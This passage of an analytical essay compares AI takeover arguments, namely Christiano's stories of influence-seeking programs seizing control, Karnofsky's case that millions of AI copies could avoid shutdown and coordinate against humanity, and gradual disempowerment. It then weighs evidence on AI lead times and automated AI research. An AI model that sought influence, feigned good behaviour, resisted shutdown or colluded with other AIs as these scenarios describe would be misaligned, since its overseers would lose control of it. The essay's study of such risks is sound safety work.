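"Slow" is relative here. Christiano suggested calling a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, compared with under 5% for an economy that doubles every 15 years. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky called the essay's heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress" disingenuous, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually think AI's large effects are further away. His objection is about dates and doesn't affect the argument. A better objection is that some technologies are useless below some threshold, as Hanson himself had said of brain emulation.

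Nothing in this argument shows that AI is dangerous. Christiano turned to that a year later in *What failure looks like* (2019), where he set aside the usual picture of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He told two other stories. In one, society loses its way through bad measurement:

1. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can easily measure, such as fewer reported crimes, and much less good at what those goals stand for, such as preventing crime.
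2. Companies and governments will rely on it more and more, because those that hold back will fall behind.
3. The measures will drift away from what people want, and fixing them will become too complicated for people to do without more machine learning.
4. So people will gradually lose the ability to steer society.

For example, investors will still own shares in increasingly profitable companies, and some will try to use their profits to change the world. But their advisers will manipulate them into believing they have succeeded.

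In the Institute's original case, people fail to respond because they have no time. In Christiano's scenario they have years, so he needs another reason for them to fail. He argues that a country that sharply restricts AI will fall behind economically and militarily, and that people will be getting richer for a while, so well-informed observers will disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. These are good reasons to expect a slow response but weaker reasons to expect every response to fail, especially since Christiano thinks people will succeed for a time by improving the measures and restricting the worst abuses.

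The other story ends more violently:

1. Training tries out huge numbers of programs and keeps the ones that perform well.
2. A program that wants influence will perform well, because this is how it gets influence, so training will not weed it out.
3. Programs like this may spread through an economy that depends on automated systems.
4. At some point people will no longer be able to recover if many of these systems fail together. The programs will then gain more by seizing influence than by behaving well.
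5. So a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could start a chain of failures after which people never regain control.

The programs do not have to plot together, because their incentives all change at about the same time, once people can no longer recover. But the story depends on influence-seeking programs turning up in many places and surviving people's attempts to find them, while the Institute's case required only one bad AI that was far enough ahead. Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce such programs. He saw some hope because training changes a program gradually, which might make it roughly well-behaved before it is clever enough to pretend.

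He still thought faster progress would make both problems worse, and that with a fast enough takeoff they would occur inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world.

In the comments, one reader suggested that many AIs might become one by merging their goals, which would avoid the difficulties people face in coordinating large organisations. Some countries might forbid this, but others would allow it to compete, until a single AI ran a whole economy and gained a decisive advantage. A gradual takeoff would then still end with one dominant system, as in the original case. Another reader complained that journalists had come away thinking the stories involved no robot armies, and pointed out that by the time people objected, every army worth anything would be robotic. Christiano's violent ending therefore does not need a local takeoff, but it still requires AIs as a group to be stronger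 than people.

### Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky argued for that kind of collective dominance ten years after he had declined to recommend the Institute. He published the argument on his blog in 2022, as Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He no longer thought the danger depended on an AI vastly more intelligent than people:

1. Developing an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Whoever builds the first AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can do will therefore be able to run several hundred million copies for about a year on the computers used to develop it.
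2. The copies can earn money to rent more computers and do research on running more copies with the same hardware, so there may soon be billions of them.
3. A population that large, with human-level skills, could find ways to avoid being switched off and gather more resources than people have.
4. So if the AIs coordinated against humanity, they could defeat it.

He took the estimate of several hundred million from a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much computing such an AI might need, assuming the AI arrived around 2036. Several hundred million would be over a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. After three or four more doublings, the number would match that of all the world's workers.

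Many critics of the Institute had assumed that if several companies and governments had AI, none of them could bring down civilisation. Karnofsky replied that this balance of power does not help if the AIs are willing to side with one another against people, because "what matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." He expected some warning signs, but compared the situation to a civil war, in which people go from not fighting to fighting quite quickly once they see a chance to win together.

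In the last step of his argument, Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AIs that coordinate to overthrow them, and he left the question of why for later posts. The argument therefore supports only the claim that AIs could win. To predict catastrophe, one must also assume that most of the AIs would have goals opposed to ours and that they would cooperate. The Institute's scenario did not need the assumption of cooperation because it involved a single AI.

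Karnofsky had changed his mind about takeoff less than it might seem. His 2011 scenario of a decisive lead had not needed a machine that rewrites its own code either. But he now accepted that the AIs themselves, and not only their owners, might take over.

His argument also keeps part of the old premise, despite the huge number of AIs, because all the copies begin with one developer. If that developer keeps them to itself and has them do research, the gains stay inside one project, which is also a local takeoff. Karnofsky thought it more likely that companies would spread AIs throughout the economy. But he considered a world with few AIs more dangerous in many ways, because a single AI could then make many copies of itself with little competition for computers.

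### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, drop more of the original case than anybody else. Their argument has no takeover in it, no sudden jump in ability and no AI that seeks power:

1. Economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well, but largely because they need human work and thought.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role, and those who refuse to use it will lose out to those who do.
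3. As these systems come to need people less, voting, striking and choosing what to buy will have less effect on them.
4. Each system influences the others, so a loss of human influence in one will spread.
5. So people may permanently lose their influence over the future, and perhaps even the means to feed themselves.

The economy is the clearest case. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and about 60% of the country's output pays for labour. Most people can reliably buy things like coffee because they earn money by doing useful work. If AI does the work instead, the money will by default go elsewhere. People might stay rich in absolute terms, through shares or a basic income, while a growing part of the economy serves purposes other than theirs. In the worst case, AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

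Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would move the problem to the state. A government funded by AI profits would not need to keep its citizens productive and reasonably willing to cooperate, as one funded by their taxes must, and its citizens would depend on it. They compare this with countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments tend to be less answerable to the public.

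The comparison with oil states is suggestive but limited. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, so institutions can survive a windfall if they are already strong. But Norway still needs its citizens as doctors, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think the danger is hard to see because no country has yet been able to do without its people.

People could lose out even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked, because owners who supervise their AIs closely would be slower than competitors who don't. The Institute's theory of Friendliness would therefore not be enough, even if it worked. But the argument holds only if competition defeats every attempt to keep people in charge. A law could require every company in a country to supervise its AIs equally closely, so that none would fall behind the others. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries to compete in the same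 way, so their conclusion depends a good deal on governments failing to reach or enforce an agreement.

They also have to assume that AI keeps improving while all this happens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share, openly or not. Laboratories might not be able to keep building better AIs through mass unemployment and political upheaval.

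A gradual loss of this kind calls for different precautions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as a risk with many agents and no single defining event. Much of the work of managing it would have to happen after AIs are in use, through deciding how society adopts them and making sure people can still meet their needs.

Michael Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) gives another reason for worry, which does not depend on AIs escaping control. He thinks the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give whoever uses it, including the power to make dangerous technologies more easily. Sharing AI makes this danger worse, because far more people could use it to design a weapon in Hanson's economy of trade and copying than if one project kept its AI to itself.

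### What Yudkowsky and Soares still assume

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Their core argument is that current methods produce AIs with strange goals, that a superintelligence with strange goals would have reason to get rid of people, and that people will have only one chance to get the goals right. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die.

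In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for *Asterisk*, Clara Collier made much the same complaint as Karnofsky and Goertzel had years earlier. She wrote that the book depends on a fast takeoff but gives the idea two sentences in the introduction and never defends it. If AI improves gradually, she argued, researchers can learn from weaker systems and will have more than one chance. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her essay that his arguments did not depend on fast takeoff. Collier thought that at least the book's certainty that everyone would die did depend on it.

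*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply by an alignment researcher, defends the book by citing its text. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "it doesn't have to be just one AI that gets smart enough." They say they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman AIs around the world, all waiting until a change of strategy would succeed militarily. In the book's online supplement, they say that whether a single AI will dominate is a hard question. The book's story is about one AI, though they chose one that cannot improve itself very much until people have already lost control.

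Yudkowsky and Soares no longer claim that one system must outgrow the world, although on the reply's interpretation, Yudkowsky still expects the first mover to seize everything if takeoff is extremely fast.

It is harder to say whether the argument works without the claim. The reply defends the "one chance" by defining what people must not build as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. By that definition, failing with a weaker AI may be instructive but does not count as a try. The author compares this to deflecting an asteroid, where people get only one attempt however much experience they have with spacecraft.

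Whether an AI could take over depends on what else is in the world. An AI that could have conquered the world of 2025 might be one of many in 2035, when people would have other AIs to help them. To be unstoppable, it would have to be far ahead of those AIs or have them on its side. The thousands of waiting AIs that Yudkowsky and Soares describe are on the same side, so the version of their argument that doesn't assume a local takeoff depends on the cooperation among AIs that Karnofsky asked his readers to suppose.

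Yudkowsky has changed his remedy more than his diagnosis. In 2008, he hoped to win the race to AI by building a Friendly one. In the book, he and Soares want governments to halt the race worldwide and make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

### Successors under law

Hanson sees intelligent machines as trading partners and descendants, and he advises waiting until problems take a substantial form. His answer to arguments like these is therefore that if many AIs live under the same system of law and trouble comes gradually, people can correct each problem as it arises and otherwise leave the future to their successors, as they always have.

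The law protects people best while AIs also depend on it. An AI that relies on courts to enforce its contracts with other AIs has some reason to stop anyone from undermining those courts to rob people. This protection is limited, because societies have often enforced contracts among the powerful while denying rights to everybody else. Christiano's investors illustrate another limit, since they lose control even though nobody takes their shares.

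The danger also depends on how many independent parties there are. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that a few companies might each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs. That would amount to "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. Hanson had said in 2008 that even twins fight, but copies of a program, unlike twins, start out with exactly the same goals. Ten minds could still check one another if their goals differed, but they could also strike a bargain far more easily than millions of separate owners could. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) says that many AIs might reach a fairly stable balance of competition and cooperation, and that their numbers might balloon as they copied themselves. Such a balance might not leave much for people, whose labour would be competing with all those copies.

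The advice to correct problems as they appear is Hanson's best point, and it applies to all the gradual arguments. A commenter on *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) asked why people couldn't fix an AI's goals early, while it is still weak. The commenter answered that a fault may be obvious but still hard to fix, and people may keep using the AI because it is "aligned enough" for its work at that stage. Christiano added that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may get no medium-sized ones to warn them before a very large one.

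Neither answer shows that correction will fail. The same commenter expected people to manage, though mostly out of a general faith in humanity, and wanted somebody to explain how. That seems to be where the argument stands. Without local fast takeoff, people have many more chances to notice and respond, and anyone predicting near-certain doom has to explain why people would waste all of them.

### New reasons for an old conclusion

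Tom Adamczewski, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, noticed the change while much of it was still under way. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), he found that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* combined a focus on the problem of giving AI the right goals, an assumption that AI would improve in a discontinuous jump, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe was likely. This jump explained why one AI could gain a decisive advantage, why nobody could solve the problem by trial and error, and why an AI might behave well until it suddenly turned on people.

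The researchers Christiano and Katja Grace had dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capability but kept the concern about AIs' goals. Others worried about misuse, wars between great powers, or competition that wears away what people value. Adamczewski thought that these last arguments rarely concerned risks to humanity's whole future, and that the newer arguments had generally received less detailed treatment than the old one. He wanted researchers to say which argument motivated them, since that affects what work is worth doing. A commenter on his page pointed out that the old argument depends on the gap between the best AI and the next best, while the new one depends on the gap between AIs and people, which can be enormous even if every AI company is level with its rivals.

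Keeping a conclusion after changing the reasons for it can be a sign that people settled on the conclusion first. Richard Ngo, another researcher, counted at least six distinct arguments in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), and thought that some explanations of the shift in arguments would be weak evidence against the field's importance. He also allowed that early supporters might have overemphasised some of their beliefs, or that others might have misread them. In either case, little had changed except the emphasis.

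The history fits that last explanation surprisingly well. In 2012, Muehlhauser published a short argument that did not depend on a hard takeoff, before *Superintelligence* appeared and before most of the evidence from modern machine learning. Karnofsky's case is stronger evidence because he had publicly rejected the Institute's reasoning and had no earlier conclusion to defend.

The conclusion did change. The Institute held that the goals of the first AGI would determine the future. Christiano, like Kulveit and colleagues, holds that people might lose their influence to many AIs, and Adamczewski noted that Christiano and Grace seemed undecided about whether to call this an existential risk. Hanson could reasonably call the result a normal succession if human values survive as one influence among many, but people who starve because AIs have outbid them for land would not call it that.

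Having several arguments makes the worry harder to dismiss. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano told an audience that they could remove almost any single factor he mentioned and some risk would remain. But Christiano's argument about influence-seeking programs, Karnofsky's about hostile copies, and Yudkowsky and Soares's about superintelligence all depend on AIs having goals that nobody intended. If developers learned to prevent that, all three arguments would lose most of their force, while Kulveit and colleagues' argument would be barely affected.

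## What AI development since 2020 shows about the two predictions

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2008 about machines nobody had built yet. Several companies now sell AI that writes software and helps with research, so we can compare some of the two men's expectations with what happened. The table lists what each view implies, based mostly on arguments they made before 2012.

| Question | Hanson's view | Yudkowsky's view |
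|---|---|---|
| How far ahead is the leading project? | Not very far, at any stage | Perhaps not far at first, but overwhelmingly far once its AI can improve itself |
| Do projects share what they learn? | Yes, through trade, leaks and common standards | They read published work but keep their best ideas, and their AIs cannot easily use what other AIs have learned |
| Where do the gains come from? | Many small improvements and a great deal of content | A few deep insights into how minds work |
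| What happens when AI does AI research? | Everybody's research speeds up | One project's research speeds up and feeds on itself |

Hanson's answers apply to the present as well as the future, which makes them easier to refute. If one company were now five years ahead of all the others, that would count heavily against him. Yudkowsky's answers about the lead and about AI research mainly concern the time after an AI becomes good at improving itself. He committed to much less about the years before that.

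### How long leaders stay ahead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In July 2026 its researcher Jaeho Lee worked out how long each model had held the highest score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, took the lead between then and June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

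Lee measured leads by model, and companies have led for longer than individual models have. The two longest leads after GPT-4's belong to o1-mini and o1, which OpenAI released one after the other, so OpenAI led for 194 days from September 2024. Its models o3-pro and GPT-5 together led for another 119 days later. Lee also counted any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference was within the margin of error.

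Other measures also show a close race. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the top four companies were within 22 points of one another in March 2026 on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Anthropic was first with 1,503 points and OpenAI fourth with 1,481. Under the Elo formula used in chess, that gap means people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. However, voters may not notice differences that matter on very hard problems.

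Followers outside this group are further behind. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each day from January to late May 2026, they measured how far back they had to go to find a date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average lag was four months, up from three in an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025. It rises to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the earlier model.

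The real lag may be longer still. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder on the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, by the team behind a private test called WeirdML, estimates that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. If this applied fully to Epoch's index, the lag would be closer to eight months than four. Epoch AI separately found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

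All of this fits Hanson's view of the gap. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, whereas the best AI companies are now weeks or months apart. But the index covers only models that outsiders can test, so it would miss a team with Yudkowsky's "brain in a box in a basement." Edwards and Emberson point out that leading companies also sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or competitive reasons.

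### What a few months could be worth

The table applies the lead formula to three of these gaps, at roughly today's pace and at faster ones. It shows how many times more capable the leader is than the follower.

| Lead | Capability doubles every four months | Every month | Every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks (median time a model stays on top) | 1.3 | 3 | 128 |
| Four months (open models) | 2 | 16 | about 170,000 |
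| Seven months (Chinese models) | 3.4 | 128 | over a billion |

These figures are illustrations, because Epoch's index does not measure how many times more capable one model is than another. The last column also assumes that the leader's capability doubles every week for as long as its lead lasts, which means about 17 doublings for a four-month lead. If the leader ran out of improvements after three doublings, it would be only eight times as capable as before.

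The table also assumes that followers stay the same amount of time behind as progress speeds up. But if AI makes research faster, it may make copying faster too, and a rival that used to need four months might need only one.

### How methods spread

So far, major advances have spread in months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares open and closed models on the WeirdML benchmark. Open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI then released o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open model of this kind, although it did not quite catch up.

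Companies behind the leaders have also learned to train better models with less computation. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek's V3.2 model of December 2025 used about a fifth as much computation in training as GPT-4, yet it scored about 20 points higher on the index. By comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are only about eight points apart. Training methods and data must have improved a great deal in less than three years, and DeepSeek, which was never in the lead, had access to enough of the improvements to achieve this result.

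One way for a developer to catch up is distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a stronger one. This counts against Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that AIs would struggle to trade what they had learned because each would in effect think in its own language. Language models may well differ in this way internally, but they all answer in human languages, and another model can learn from those answers.

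Distillation requires access to the leader's AI, so a company could prevent it by keeping its best model to itself, but it would give up the income from selling access. Hanson expected companies to sell, and they mostly do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, accounts for 4.5% of all public code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. Anthropic is therefore renting out artificial programmers, much as Hanson thought the first firm with brain emulations would rent out its engineers.

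### Simple methods or accumulated knowledge

In October 2017 the two men resumed their argument, this time about AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions had learned partly from human experts' games, but AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself and surpassed the best human players within three days. Its design was also simpler, using one neural network instead of two.

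Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and the program became stronger by discarding all of it. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson's view, a single laboratory should not pull far ahead like this, because adapting AI to any field should require many parts from many companies. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted the earlier AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He concluded that "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

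Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. He suggested that Hanson's supporters might fall back on the claim that many facts about the real world are slow to learn, however fast an AI thinks. If so, he wanted them to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple and general tool, like the methods computers use to sort lists. Such tools can be superhuman at particular tasks, but people solve most problems by combining many of them in complicated ways. He had claimed that simple tools would not be enough, not that researchers had already found them all. He cared about whether one small system could outgrow the whole world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He had estimated that AI with such a broad range might take centuries at past rates of progress.

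Both replies have some merit, though Hanson's estimate of centuries now looks very hard to defend. AlphaGo Zero showed that a general method can replace a lot of human knowledge. But the rules of Go allowed it to practice without limit and check perfectly who had won, and it didn't have to learn about anything else.

One reader who found Hanson more convincing named two discoveries that would change his mind: a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and much the same throughout, and AI that kept getting more capable over a long period without becoming more complex. Language models come fairly close to the second. Developers have made them much more capable by training broadly similar networks on more data with more computation, and the same network can translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems without a separate module built for each.

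This counts against Hanson's claim that a capable mind needs thousands of separately improved parts. His example of Lenat's Cyc project has held up even worse. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective comparison of the two men's predictions, finds that Yudkowsky was clearly right to think Cyc unpromising, since modern systems don't need its knowledge.

But language models, unlike AlphaGo Zero, learn from human knowledge, in the form of an immense amount of text. Hanson had said that an AI would have to inherit much of what humanity already knows. Training also takes resources that no basement team has. By Epoch AI's more speculative estimates, xAI used about 24 times as much computation to train Grok 4 in 2025 as OpenAI had used for GPT-4 two years earlier. Even AlphaGo Zero depended on existing ideas, such as a network design called ResNets. Yudkowsky suggested that DeepMind's advantage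 came partly from its skill in using such ideas and partly from Google's own chips.

More recent progress again partly resembles AlphaGo Zero's. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. This favours Yudkowsky on the power of general methods but not on locality, because progress sped up while the lead kept passing between developers.

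In September 2021, in written comments to Jaan Tallinn, Yudkowsky said that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had argued for against Hanson. He took this as a reminder that reality can be more extreme than the part of his theory he is sure of. It is also a problem for his original scenario. If AI becomes very capable before it can improve itself, many people will already have powerful AI when self-improvement begins, and one project will find it harder to take the world by surprise. One commenter on a later discussion thought that deep learning had contradicted both men's predictions, in different ways, rather than favoring either.

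### How much AI research AI now does

The strongest recent evidence on self-improvement comes from Amodei's company, Anthropic, whose *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's work has changed. Its staff wrote their code themselves until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit whole files.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*. At level 0, AI plays no part in the work. At level 3 it does large parts of a task under close human direction, and at level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5 it works with no human involvement. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.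 More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but none had reached level 5.

This is a very fast change, but all the figures come from Anthropic. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company calls the index a prototype and compiled it from internal records, including Slack messages. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company shared the 26% figure with three other measurements meant to convey the pace of AI development.

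Claude could lead a quarter of the work without making research much faster. Suppose that the 26% is a share of working time, that the tasks have to be done one after another, and that Claude reduces the time for its share to zero. Research would then go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If Claude also saved a fifth of the time on the other 64%, where it collaborates, research would go about 1.6 times as fast.

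According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. One reason, according to The Next Web, is that Claude now writes so much code that the people who review it have become the bottleneck. Häggström had warned in 2013 that the parts of research an AI cannot speed up would limit the whole.

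METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's February case about the risk from automated research and judged that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it. These criticisms concern the February report, but they are a good reason not to put too much weight on the August estimate either.

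Other companies are getting similar help. Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa of Epoch AI studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. On about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025, contributors added code that would normally take a great deal of effort. A year later, they did so on about 8% of working days. One company's code is a narrow sample, and the contributors may have changed in other ways. Still, the increase suggests that AI is speeding up work at more than one leading laboratory, as Hanson would expect.

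### Whether the improvement can sustain itself

A project can use AI in all of its research without setting off an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the conditions under which one would begin. It represents AI development as loops in which better AI speeds up research and research produces better AI. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

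For example, suppose that a 1% improvement in AI makes research 0.5% faster, and that each 1% increase in research speed eventually makes AI 1.2% better. The product is 0.6, so a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on. The total comes to 2.5%, and there it stops. If the product were above 1, each round of improvement would be larger than the last. (These numbers are invented.)

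Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger. They also distinguish narrow from broad improvement, because an AI might keep getting better at the tests AI researchers use without improving much at other valuable work. A company with such an AI could be far ahead of its rivals on those tests but have little power over the world, so its lead would be local without making it dominant.

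*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar condition as a "recursive reproduction number", much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. It compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress becomes harder. Above the threshold, each development cycle amplifies small improvements, and below it they die away. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter illustrated the same idea with a nuclear reactor, but the 2026 paper uses quantities that a company could try to measure.

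A simple equation illustrates the difference between fast progress and self-sustaining progress. Suppose that AI's growth rate is

*g* = *b* · *A*<sup>*f* − *d*</sup>,

where *A* is its capability, *b* is the basic productivity of research, *f* is the strength of the feedback and *d* measures how quickly progress gets harder. If *f* is larger than *d*, growth speeds up as AI improves. If *d* is larger, growth slows down. Doubling *b*, perhaps by spending more money, doubles the growth rate in both cases but does not turn one into the other.

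*Recursive Criticality* concludes from its model that AI can improve rapidly without any self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate. The faster rise in Epoch's index since 2024 is therefore not evidence that a takeoff has begun, nor would a steady rise be evidence against one. For example, if each cycle took four months and its improvement were 5% larger than the last, the improvements would take almost five years to double in size.

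Both models are mainly about speed. One company could pass the threshold alone, or a whole industry could pass it if its firms used one another's AIs. Experts disagree about how likely anyone is to pass it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, says some participants saw AI research by AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The report still calls increasingly automated research a possible source of major strategic surprise.

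### Why a close race does not settle the dispute

In his comments to Tallinn, Yudkowsky distinguished two stages, using images they had worked out together. AI may first go down a "slide", improving quickly because developers use more computation. If it slides far enough, it goes over an "edge", after which it can improve itself all the way to superintelligence. He was not sure where the edge was. He thought the mathematician John von Neumann could very likely go over it if he could think at high speed, read his own source code and experiment on copies of himself. In his view, an AI well above that level certainly would, and a much weaker one might.

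If this is right, companies could stay close together throughout the gradual stage, and one could still leave the others behind in the later stage. The rankings since 2023 are therefore weak evidence about that later stage. Suppose a race as close as this one had a 90% chance of happening on Hanson's view and a 60% chance on Yudkowsky's. Someone who was undecided between them should now favour Hanson by 60 to 40. Other people would choose different numbers, but the evidence would be decisive only if a close race were very unlikely on Yudkowsky's view.

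It would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view, however, if several companies worked for years with AIs that were well above the best human researchers and able to redesign themselves, and no company pulled away from the others. The lack of a takeoff at today's level of AI is much weaker evidence, since people still supervise the work Claude leads and no part of Anthropic's research runs without them.

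Hanson's view would be hard to defend if followers stopped keeping pace as research sped up. The best sign would be a rise in the time a rival needs to catch up relative to the time AI takes to double its capability. If both fell from four months to one, the leader would remain twice as capable as the follower. If doubling fell to one month while catching up still took four, the leader would be 16 times as capable, and Hanson would have to explain why trade and leaks had not closed the gap. An even clearer sign would be a company that stopped selling its best AI, used it only for its own research, and kept moving further ahead.

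Outsiders might not see that happen, because the public rankings would no longer include the model that mattered. Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that companies could take and share fairly easily. Raj reports that Anthropic says it will keep publishing its figures and bring in independent evaluators. One company's figures would show whether its research was accelerating, but people would need the same figures from its rivals to know whether the gains were staying within that company.
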